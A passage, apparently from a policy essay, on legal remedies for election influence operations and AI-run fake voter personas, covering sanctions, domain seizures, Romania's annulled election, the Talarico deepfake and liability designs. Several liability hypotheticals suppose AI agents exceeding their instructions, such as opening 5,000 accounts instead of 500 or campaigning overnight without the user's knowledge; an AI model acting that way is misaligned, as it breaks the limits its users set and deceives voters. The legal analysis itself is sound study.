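The indictment came too late to protect voters in 2016. On the day of the 2018 midterms, however, the American military cut off the agency's internet access, The Washington Post reported. This didn't require a trial, but the government had to be confident in its intelligence and willing to attack a network in another country.

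### Sanctions and seized domains

The Doppelganger campaign copied the websites of newspapers such as Le Monde and Der Spiegel and filled the copies with pro-Russian articles. The EU sanctioned two Russian companies behind it, the Social Design Agency and Structura, in July 2023, and the United States followed in March 2024. The American sanctions freeze any property the companies have in the United States and forbid Americans from doing business with them. The sanctions may not trouble a contractor whose client is the Russian government, but they give American payment firms and model providers a strong reason to refuse its business.

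Sanctions also helped prosecutors act against the websites. On September 4, 2024, two months before the presidential election, the Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 Doppelganger domains. Prosecutors argued that the operators had broken sanctions and money laundering laws when they paid for the domains, and trademark law when they imitated newspapers. With a warrant, the government can have the company that manages a domain replace the fake newspaper with an official notice, even if it never catches the operators.

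Seizing domains also doesn't stop anyone from buying new ones. Assuming a realistic price of $15 each, replacing all 32 seized domains would cost $480. Meta found that the Russian firm behind Doppelganger was still buying advertisements in 2026, after the seizure and sanctions on two continents.

A smaller case in July 2024 came closer to AI agents. The Justice Department said that a Russian operation linked to the state broadcaster RT had used AI software to create fictitious people, many of them supposedly American, and run their accounts on X. Investigators searched 968 accounts and seized two domains that the operators had used to create email addresses for them. X suspended the accounts. The department announced no arrests. Seizing domains that every persona depended on is more efficient than finding personas one at a time, but the operators could have avoided the problem by spreading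 the accounts over many email services.

### Blocking services and annulling a vote

A government that can't reach a foreign company can order its own internet providers to block the company's service. In August 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court gave X 24 hours to name a legal representative in the country, during a dispute over orders to suspend accounts. X didn't comply, and Brazilians began to lose access on August 31. The court restored it on October 8, after X had blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines.

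Brazil's block of X worked because the company wanted its Brazilian users back. An anonymous operator of fake voters doesn't depend on any one service in that way. The block also cut off users who had done nothing wrong for more than five weeks, including the day of the municipal elections.

Blocking a foreign model is also quick but incomplete. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority moved to block the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek two days after asking the company how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the order couldn't affect anyone who ran a copy privately.

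Romania used the most drastic remedy. On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate few had expected to do well, won the first round of the presidential election with 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later, the president declassified intelligence documents describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active for Georgescu in the last two weeks of the campaign, and one TikTok user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. On December 6, two days before the runoff and with voting abroad already under way, the court annulled the entire election.

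The judges cited money from undeclared sources and the opaque use of digital technologies and AI in breach of election law. They did not have to establish who had run the accounts. Annulment is therefore the only tool in the table that can undo an operation's effect while the operator remains unknown.

That also makes annulment easy to abuse. The documents suggested that Russia was involved but contained little proof, and the news site Snoop later reported that Romanian tax officials had traced one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. If a court will void an election because of fake accounts, a candidate who expects to lose could run some in the rival's name. A foreign state that only wants to discredit elections would succeed whether or not the court annulled the vote. The Venice Commission, which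 advises European governments on constitutional law, concluded in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and not on classified intelligence alone.

Romanians voted again in May 2025 and elected Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Georgescu could not run because the election authorities had rejected his candidacy in March.

### The Talarico video

In October 2024, American authorities had to judge a case within days, shortly before the presidential election. A video on X showed a man who claimed to be a former student of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, and falsely accused Walz of abusing him. American intelligence officials said that month that Russian operators had created and spread false allegations about Walz.

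The next day, the real Zyon Lewis, a former pupil of Talarico's, told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had been a great teacher who never abused him. He assumed that someone had taken pictures from his Facebook account. A detection tool rated the two clips in the post 99.1 and 99.8 percent likely to be AI-generated. Like any detector's score, this would have been weak evidence alone. Lewis's denial settled that the video was fake, but neither the denial nor the score could show who had made it.

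The evidence for a link to Russia is different in kind:

- Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the new material had earlier shared videos by Storm-1516, a Russian network, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).
- The video resembled Storm-1516's earlier work. In 2024 the network spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, as Jessica Brandt recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.
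- Researchers from the analysis firms Graphika and Alethea reached the same conclusion as Clemson's. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) adds that Storm-1516 has been linked to Russian military intelligence.

Russia's embassy did not immediately respond to the allegation and has denied interfering in American elections in the past. Hany Farid, a deepfake expert at Dartmouth College, found that AI had probably generated the video and said it was consistent with earlier campaigns run just before elections. His analysis supports the other evidence but doesn't identify a country, because anyone can use the same tools just before an election.

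Two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, discussed a classified report on Russian efforts the day after the video appeared. But Congress had received the report around the time the video went online, and neither lawmaker is quoted as saying that it covered the video. The report is better evidence that Russia was active in the midterms than that Russia made this fake. According to *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026), both lawmakers also hedged about how explicit Russia's actions had been.

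Nothing published shows that an AI agent ran the account. According to *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), a post in a partisan newsletter, someone created the account in September and left it idle for a month. Fifteen bots then shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. A person could have done all of this with an AI video tool and conventional bots, in which case a ban on agents would not have applied.

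Brandt writes that X suspended the account after about a day, by which time the video had more than 850,000 views. Meduza reports more than 1.3 million for one post. View counts can be a poor measure of how many people watched. Bloomberg found that another Russian network, Matryoshka, inflated its counts, with some clips gaining 200,000 views in an hour and then no more. But the Talarico video did spread beyond the original account, and copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

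Chatbots also repeated the accusation, and suspending an account on X doesn't correct answers they have already given. When the monitoring company NewsGuard asked almost 24 hours after the post whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini, its AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the subject. Brandt attributes this to a "data void", a period when a false claim is online but reliable reporting on it isn't.

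### Enough proof for a warning, but not for a court

A government could warn the public that the Talarico video was fake and that Russia was behind it. Lewis's denial was enough to support the first claim, which was also more useful to someone about to vote in Texas. A government that waits until it can name the operator may warn voters too late to help them.

The second claim rests mainly on patterns. If a new video uses the same format as earlier ones and the same accounts spread it, the same group probably made it. Analysts can reasonably publish that conclusion with a stated level of confidence, because they can correct a mistake later. Graphika had "high confidence" in the link to Storm-1516, according to Shalev.

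A criminal court needs much more evidence. A prosecutor would have to name a defendant and prove beyond a reasonable doubt what that person did and intended. The link to Storm-1516 doesn't identify the person who made the video or wrote the post. A defense lawyer could also point out that an imitator might copy the format and pay the same accounts to share the result. To answer that, the prosecutor would need login or payment records, messages or a witness. Intelligence agencies may have such evidence, but the Concord case shows why they might not let a court use it.

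The other tools fall in between. To seize a domain, investigators have to persuade a judge that there is probable cause to connect it with a crime. To impose sanctions, officials need a factual basis that would survive a lawsuit, but they can rely partly on classified evidence.

The pattern evidence would weaken if AI agents varied the format and accounts from one video to the next. Analysts could still call a video fake if the person shown in it came forward and denied making the accusation, but nobody can do that when the accuser is invented.

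### What the United States cut before the midterms

Federal agencies issued such warnings quickly in 2024. That October, a video appeared to show someone destroying ballots for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The next day, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, publicly attributed it to Russia.

The Trump administration closed or cut most of the units that did this work in 2025:

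- In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Her memo also limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign principals to register, to conduct that resembles traditional espionage.
- CISA put employees who had worked on election disinformation on leave and stopped funding a center through which election offices shared information about threats.
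- In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation.
- In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

Bondi said she wanted to free resources for more pressing priorities and to prevent what she called weaponization of the department. Rubio and Gabbard argued that the government had used the fight against foreign disinformation to censor Americans, and Gabbard also considered her center redundant. The censorship concern has some basis because federal officials had contacted platforms about posts that included lawful speech by Americans. Two states and several users sued, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they lacked standing and did not decide whether the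 contacts were lawful.

That argument is stronger against asking platforms to remove posts than against telling the public that a video is fake. A public statement leaves the video online and lets people judge the claim for themselves.

Critics say the cuts came at a bad time. "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down," Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Drozdiak. DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* that states and companies reported less federal help before the midterms. Brandt directed the Foreign Malign Influence Center before it closed, so she has a personal stake in the debate, but her account of the Talarico video doesn't depend on it.

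The staff losses extend beyond foreign influence. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that thousands of federal workers with election security duties have left. Clark and Fifield (2026), in *Inside Trump's Effort to "Take Over" the Midterm Elections*, report that at least 75 nonpartisan career staff have left and that the political appointees who replaced them include ten people who helped Trump try to overturn the 2020 election. The two figures clearly cover different groups, and neither shows how many people still tracked foreign operations in October 2026.

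The intelligence agencies still collected information on foreign campaigns and wrote the classified report for Congress, which also covered China, Iran and North Korea. They found no country trying to hack voting systems or change votes. Warner and Himes said they had better access under Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, according to *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A White House spokeswoman told Drozdiak that the administration was protecting elections by prosecuting election crimes and securing voting infrastructure.

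Public warnings are harder to find. CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the Talarico video. By the evening before the election, Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*, had found no statement naming Russia from CISA, the FBI or the director of national intelligence. Shalev's partisan newsletter may have missed a statement, but a prominent federal warning would have been hard to miss.

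Researchers and opposition politicians filled some of the gap. In September, Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* described fake accounts and manipulated media. In October, Himes told reporters "It's a carnival out there", according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). But Republican voters may discount a Democrat's warning that Russia is attacking Democrats, because he has an obvious interest in giving it. An agency that has also exposed fakes aimed at Republicans would be more credible.

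### How the EU regulates foreign services

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there must assess the risks they pose to elections, including from fake accounts and automated use, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a platform that fails to do this up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, without having to find the person who ran the accounts.

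The Commission acted quickly after Romania's first round. On December 5, 2024, it ordered TikTok to preserve data, and 12 days later it opened a formal case over whether the company had done enough about coordinated manipulation. A year later it had not reached a decision.

The European Commission took about two years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025 for three violations. X sold blue check marks without meaningfully verifying who the buyers were, which the Commission found deceived people about whether accounts were authentic. The worthless signatures in the Biden robocall case created a similar problem. X also kept a poor public archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted data. At the end of 2025, the Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal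 content and information manipulation, and whether Meta did enough about deceptive advertising and disinformation.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Each political ad must have a label naming the sponsor and a notice stating the ad's cost and whether the sponsor targeted particular groups. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU generally may not buy such ads. Companies based outside the EU must appoint a legal representative if they provide political advertising services in the EU. Fines can reach 6 percent of a sponsor's or provider's annual income or turnover.

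The rules cover campaigns that a party runs in-house as well as ads it pays for, so they could apply to a party's own network of fake voters. They exempt political opinions that people express in a personal capacity. That exemption would probably cover a European counterpart of the volunteer with the 200 replies. If 500 accounts appeared to belong to volunteers, an investigator would have to find out whether one party was running them all before deciding whether the exemption applied.

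Google responded in November 2024 by announcing that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the rules took full effect, and Meta announced its own withdrawal in July 2025. Google objected to the broad definition of political advertising and the lack of reliable information on local elections, while Meta called the requirements unworkable. Their withdrawal makes it harder for a foreign sponsor to buy openly political ads on the largest platforms, though Doppelganger never relied on honestly labeled ads. It also deprives ordinary parties of a legal and fairly transparent way to advertise, and gives them another reason to use unpaid posts, where an AI agent is most useful and least visible.

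The EU can make demands like these because few large companies would give up its market. A small country has less leverage. Schroeder and colleagues point to limited regulatory capacity in many African states, and a platform might leave such a market rather than build a compliance system for it. Even the EU has faced retaliation. In December 2025, weeks after the fine against X, the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of promoting censorship. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act.

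## Who should be liable, and for how much

A government that can fine a platform but not the operator of the AI agents on it still has to decide whether the platform deserves the fine. To compare the options for liability, suppose the law forbids one person or organization from posing as many separate voters. A candidate for Congress asks a consultant for "online support" and leaves the details to him. His AI agents run 5,000 personas that pose as local voters and praise the candidate. The consultant makes a $100,000 profit, and the candidate narrowly wins.

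### How large the fine has to be

A fine deters a violator who compares costs and benefits if

p × F > B

where p is the chance of punishment, F is the fine and B is the gain. At the invented success rates used earlier for detection, tracing, reach and penalty, p is 0.0225. To outweigh the consultant's $100,000, the fine would have to exceed 100,000 ÷ 0.0225, or about $4.4 million.

That is more than 100 times the FEC's average penalty in 2025. The average penalty would leave the consultant most of his profit even if he were certain to be punished. Lawmakers have considered much larger sums for AI developers. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, state laws on the most advanced models cap liability at $1 million to $3 million, and a bipartisan federal draft would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. Even a $3 million fine would deter the consultant only if the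 chance of punishment were above 3.3 percent.

The fine could be set per fake persona. At $1,000 each, an operator who made a $100,000 profit from 5,000 personas would owe $5 million, while someone with two would owe $2,000. The operator could challenge a fine of 50 times his profit under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines.

Doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the fine in the formula, and probably more in practice. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that there is much stronger evidence for deterrence from the certainty of getting caught than from the severity of the punishment.

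### When he can't pay or she has already won

The part of a fine that exceeds what someone owns has no extra effect. If the consultant has $200,000 that the authorities could seize and a 2.25 percent chance of being punished, a $5 million fine costs him $4,500 on average. A $50 million fine costs him the same. Taking the $200,000 would deter him only if the chance of punishment were above 50 percent. Steve Kramer's unpaid fine for the fake Biden calls shows that the problem is real. A legislature can respond with penalties other than money, such as prison or a ban on paid campaign work, collect money in advance, or make someone richer liable as well.

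The candidate's gain is harder to estimate. Suppose the seat is worth $10 million to her and her backers, and the personas raise her chance of winning by one percentage point. Before the vote, that increase is worth $100,000. If she wins, she holds a seat worth $10 million, and her donors may help her pay any fine.

Taking away her seat would match the gain better. If she had an even chance of winning, the expected loss would have been 0.5 × 0.0225 × $10 million, or $112,500, slightly more than the personas were worth to her. But removing her would also overturn her voters' choice, and it would be as easy to abuse as annulling an election. It isn't available in her case anyway, because the Constitution makes each house of Congress the judge of its own members' elections.

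### Who answers for the agents

The candidate hired a person and the person used software, and American law treats the two relationships differently.

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else and under that person's control. A candidate is generally responsible for what her agent does with "actual authority", meaning what he reasonably believes she wants. A consultant could reasonably believe that she wanted fake voters if she ordered from his price list and it offered "5,000 local voices", but not if they had only ever discussed advertisements.

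A candidate can also become responsible for what her consultant did by ratifying it afterward, for example if she learns about his AI personas and keeps paying for them. Avoiding the details doesn't always protect her, because a person can ratify an act even when she knows she lacks important facts about it. Employers are liable for much of what employees do on the job, even when the employees disobey orders. But a consultant is usually an independent contractor, and clients are liable for contractors in fewer situations, such as when they authorized the wrongful act or were careless in choosing the contractor.

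Software can't be an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a legal summary that courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even if a program malfunctions in a way nobody expected. So if the consultant told his agents to open 500 accounts and they opened 5,000, he couldn't blame them as an employer might blame a disobedient employee.

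A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, according to The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who’s Actually Liable?* (2026). It rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity and made the airline pay for the bot's bad advice. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, goes further. In civil cases, it bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

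But people are not liable for everything their tools do. Under ordinary negligence law, the person suing has to show carelessness. The consultant was careless if he let his agents open accounts without any limit. Someone who asked a personal agent to sort his email probably wasn't careless if it campaigned overnight without his knowledge, but he would have a much weaker defense if he found out and left it running. A criminal charge that requires intent would be harder to prove against either of them.

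Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that some experts doubt American law covers agents that act on their own. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* defends a proposal to impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Under that proposal, a court could find that an agent had broken the law even if no human intended the violation. Such a finding would establish that a campaign ban had been violated, but the court would still need a person or company to pay.

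### Eight designs

| Design | Who pays | What the accuser must prove | Who can evade it | Lawful speech at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability of the principal | Whoever ran or ordered the personas | That the personas were fake and acted for the accused | Operators nobody can trace | Volunteers whose agents misbehave |
| Certification by a campaign officer | The officer and the campaign | A false certificate, plus knowledge or a failure to ask | Outside groups and individuals | Small campaigns' use of honest chatbots |
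| Campaign liability for vendors and outside groups | The campaign | A contract, a request or knowing help | Groups that act without being asked | Ordinary contact between campaigns and their supporters |
| Duty of care with a safe harbor | The platform or other intermediary | Missing precautions | Operators who need no regulated intermediary | Real users whom platforms remove to be safe |
| Burden shifting | The accused | Enough to make the accused answer | Anyone still unidentified | People who kept no records |
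| Private suits | The defendant | The violation and usually an injury | Defendants who are poor or abroad | Critics who can't afford a lawyer |
| Whistleblower rewards | The violator, through the penalty | The original offense, with an insider's help | People who work alone | People whom false tips accuse |
| Bonds or insurance | The registered operator or its insurer | A violation by a registered agent | Anyone who doesn't register | Groups that can't afford the premium |

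### Reaching the consultant

Strict liability, which doesn't depend on intent or carelessness, is the most direct way to hold the consultant liable. A regulator would have to show that he ran the accounts, but not what he told his agents to do. The law should name both the person who runs the personas and the person who orders them. Otherwise the consultant could argue that the agents acted on the candidate's behalf and that she was the only principal.

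This makes only the last step of enforcement easier. If it raised the chance of a penalty from 50 to 90 percent once the authorities had reached him, p would rise from 0.0225 to 0.0405, and the fine needed would fall to about $2.5 million.

Strict liability also creates a free speech problem. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. It reasoned that booksellers under such a law would sell only books they had inspected. The volunteer who read a dozen of her agent's 200 replies would face similar pressure to post only what she had read. A legislature could reduce the problem by applying strict liability to the number of false identities a person runs, not to what they post, and by exempting anyone with only a few.

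Shifting the burden of proof to the consultant would help if he claimed that the 5,000 accounts belonged to real supporters. Brazil lets judges shift the burden in some disputes over synthetic content. American courts would probably be less willing to allow it, because in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958) the Supreme Court refused to let California make taxpayers prove that they had not engaged in forbidden advocacy. A narrower rule would require paid consultants to keep logs of their agents' accounts and let a civil court draw conclusions from missing logs. The consultant would then have to explain his records, without any burden of proof falling on ordinary voters.

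A reward for insiders could do more, because an insider solves both detection and tracing. With those two steps settled, the chance of punishment in the example rises to 25 percent. If there were a 30 percent chance that an insider would come forward, the overall chance would be

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.0225 ≈ 0.091

and the fine needed to deter the consultant would fall from $4.4 million to about $1.1 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. However, 30 percent of the consultant's $200,000 is only $60,000, which may not be enough for an employee to risk a career in politics. If his agents do all the work, he may have no employee to tempt.

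Private suits depend less on regulators, but a voter would struggle to show that the personas harmed her. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, in which researchers found that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A statute can set fixed damages, but federal courts still require a concrete injury. The losing candidate could more easily show an injury and would have a strong motive to investigate. She would also have a motive to sue over her opponent's genuine supporters, so the law should make her pay the other side's legal costs if she had no reasonable basis for the claim.

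A bond would solve the problem of collecting the money. An operator would deposit it when registering his agents and lose it after a violation. Registration should also make agents easier to trace. If violators had a 25 percent chance of being punished, the bond would have to exceed $400,000 to outweigh a $100,000 gain, and many honest texting vendors couldn't easily set aside that much. Insurance would spread the cost, but insurers generally don't cover deliberate wrongdoing. A consultant who planned to run agents posing as voters wouldn't register them or post a bond.

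### Reaching the candidate

The candidate's best defense is that she asked only for online support. Requiring a campaign officer to certify which AI agents the campaign and its vendors use, and how many accounts those agents run, would make that defense harder to use. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports and punishes those who knowingly certify false ones.

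To sign honestly, the officer would have to ask the consultant what "online support" meant. If the consultant admitted to the personas, she could fire him or knowingly sign a false statement. If he lied in writing, the campaign would have a defense and prosecutors would have evidence of his intent. If the officer never asked, the law could treat that as a violation. Having to ask seems a modest burden for a campaign that already reports its spending.

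A stricter rule would make the campaign automatically liable for its vendors, so nobody would have to prove what the candidate or her officer knew. The campaign chose the consultant and could have demanded his logs before paying him. It probably also has more money than he does, at least until the election is over. The rule should cover subcontractors too, or the consultant could pay another firm to run the personas.

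A campaign should be liable for what an outside group does only if it requested the activity, paid for it or knowingly helped. Chris Taylor's campaign in Wisconsin could not control the group that texted voters about her, and federal restrictions on coordination discourage candidates for Congress from supervising such groups. If campaigns were liable for everything these groups did, an opponent could create one, use it to run fake supporters and leave the campaign with the fine. A candidate who avoided all three kinds of involvement could still benefit from a group that needed no instructions, and only the group would be fined.

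### Reaching the platform

In the United States, most lawsuits against a platform over the personas would fail because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith. It doesn't block federal criminal cases, and it doesn't protect the consultant, because he produced the posts himself.

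Section 230's protection is less certain when a platform promotes a post. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 didn't apply. Another appeals court ruled for Facebook in a similar dispute in 2025. A duty to keep login records or submit to audits is more likely to fall outside Section 230, since it doesn't make the platform liable for what any post says. Congress could remove the doubt by writing an exception, which a state can't do.

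A general duty of care would leave platforms guessing. Courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the chance and size of the harm it would prevent, but nobody can put a reliable price on 5,000 fake voters. A safe harbor is more predictable because it protects a company that has taken specified steps. For this case, the steps could include:

- testing for large groups of accounts with a common operator
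- keeping login records for five years
- responding to credible reports within 24 hours during a campaign
- publishing audited error rates and offering quick appeals.

The RISE Act, a 2025 bill, applied the same idea to AI developers. According to VentureBeat, the bill would protect them from certain lawsuits if they published information about their models and kept it current. They would lose that protection if they acted recklessly or missed a 30-day deadline for updates. Thirty days would be far too slow for a campaign. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on aviation, nuclear energy and other industries to argue that good documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers, which gives them a reason to keep records that regulators can also use.

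Under these rules, a platform would be fined if it ignored a report showing 3,000 of the personas on a single server, but not if it took every step and still missed the 5,000. The fine could be much smaller than the consultant's, because a platform is easy to find. If a platform saved $100,000 by skipping the checks and an audit had an even chance of exposing this, a fine above $200,000 would be enough to deter it.

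The error rates and appeals belong on the list because a platform that paid only for the fakes it missed would have an incentive to delete the volunteer's account too.

### Reaching the model provider

Section 230 probably doesn't protect a company whose model wrote the personas' posts. The provision covers information from another "information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A model that invents 5,000 hometowns and life stories has created at least part of the information. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 oral argument that AI output might fall outside the protection, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have said that it shouldn't apply. The company would have a better argument if its model had only translated posts that the consultant wrote.

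Without this protection, a provider can be sued, but the plaintiff must still identify a law that the provider has broken. Product liability law is one possibility. The AI Downside describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge treated a chatbot as a product and let wrongful-death and negligence claims proceed. However, a voter who read a fake post has not suffered a comparable harm.

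New liability for AI companies has support in both parties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that holding AI creators liable was the "best way to guarantee safety" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators want civil and criminal liability for users as well as makers, liability that could extend to someone like the consultant.

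However, many of the proposals concern disasters. In the July 2026 version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a "catastrophic risk" involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The harm from fake voters is far below that threshold. The advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state law that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm but exempt the businesses and people who use their models. That division makes some sense for an accident that only the developer could have prevented, but it would be backwards for fake voters, because the consultant chose to deceive people.

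The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so it is more relevant to agents that exceed their instructions. In the consultant's case, the developer could reply that its customer intended the personas. If the consultant had asked for 50 honest posts and the agents had invented 5,000 people to smear a rival, the rival would have a better claim against the developer. It is less clear that a deceived voter would count as someone the model had acted against.

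The bill's sponsors also want civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). But most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in April 2027, they would apply from October 2028, a few weeks before the next presidential election.

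None of this helps much if the consultant runs an open-weight model. The Future of Life Institute's draft would keep the developer of such a model liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. Extending that rule to fake voters would make the developer liable for strangers' political posts that it could not see or stop. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source development even without that extension.

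*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) defends strict liability by comparing advanced AI to activities that remain dangerous no matter how careful people are. Its examples are AI systems that hacked other companies. The argument is much weaker for a model that writes comments about a congressional race, because that task is harmless when the customer is honest.

Europe hasn't settled the question either. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with AI agents.

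### Stopping the personas before the vote

Stopping an operation early reduces what the violator gains, so a smaller fine can deter it. Suppose the consultant's client pays him for each day that the personas are active, so his $100,000 profit builds up evenly over 30 days. If the platform stops them after three days, he makes $10,000, and the fine needed to deter him falls from $4.4 million to about $444,000. Adding the whistleblower reward lowers it to about $110,000, which he could pay.

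A label is the fastest remedy that poses little risk to honest users. The platform could write "These 5,000 accounts appear to share an operator" and stop recommending their posts while it investigates. If 10 percent of the accounts belonged to real voters, it would have wrongly labeled 500 people. That is a serious mistake, but the platform can correct it before the election, and those voters could keep posting in the meantime. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may falsely call someone a bot to discredit them, so the platform shouldn't label accounts because of a rival campaign's complaint without technical evidence.

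Brazil offers a partial model for appeals. A platform that removes certain kinds of illegal paid posts must tell the user why and allow an appeal. The user can also ask a court to restore the post by showing that it was lawful. Boselli and colleagues welcome these protections but consider them too narrow. During a campaign, an appeal would also need a decision before the vote.

An injunction is slower but can require the consultant himself to act. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, usually for up to 14 days. An order to preserve logs or stop running accounts under invented names would be easier to defend than an order not to praise the candidate, because American courts are very reluctant to forbid speech in advance. The FEC is poorly placed to ask for an injunction, since it must first find probable cause and try to settle.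 A law could let state election officials or a rival candidate go to court directly.

If nobody knows who runs the personas, the plaintiff must first ask the platform to identify the operator, and courts usually require evidence of a sound claim before unmasking an anonymous speaker. Even then, a court order against the operator may not bind the platform. In 2018 California's Supreme Court refused to make Yelp remove reviews that a lower court had found defamatory, and Section 230 was central to the decision.

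France has a faster procedure. Under a 2018 law, a judge must rule within 48 hours on requests to stop the spread of misleading claims in the three months before a national vote. The law applies only if the claims are being spread deliberately, on a large scale and by artificial or automated means. In the first test of the law, in May 2019, two politicians asked a Paris court to make Twitter remove a post by the interior minister about protesters at a hospital. The court refused because the post was exaggerated but not wholly invented, and nothing showed that it had spread artificially.

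The 5,000 personas would meet the artificial-spread requirement, but their only false claims might be about who they are. A fast procedure for fake voters would need a different test, such as strong evidence that one operator controls the accounts. Most of that evidence is held by the platform, so the judge would have to order the platform to hand over the login records within hours.
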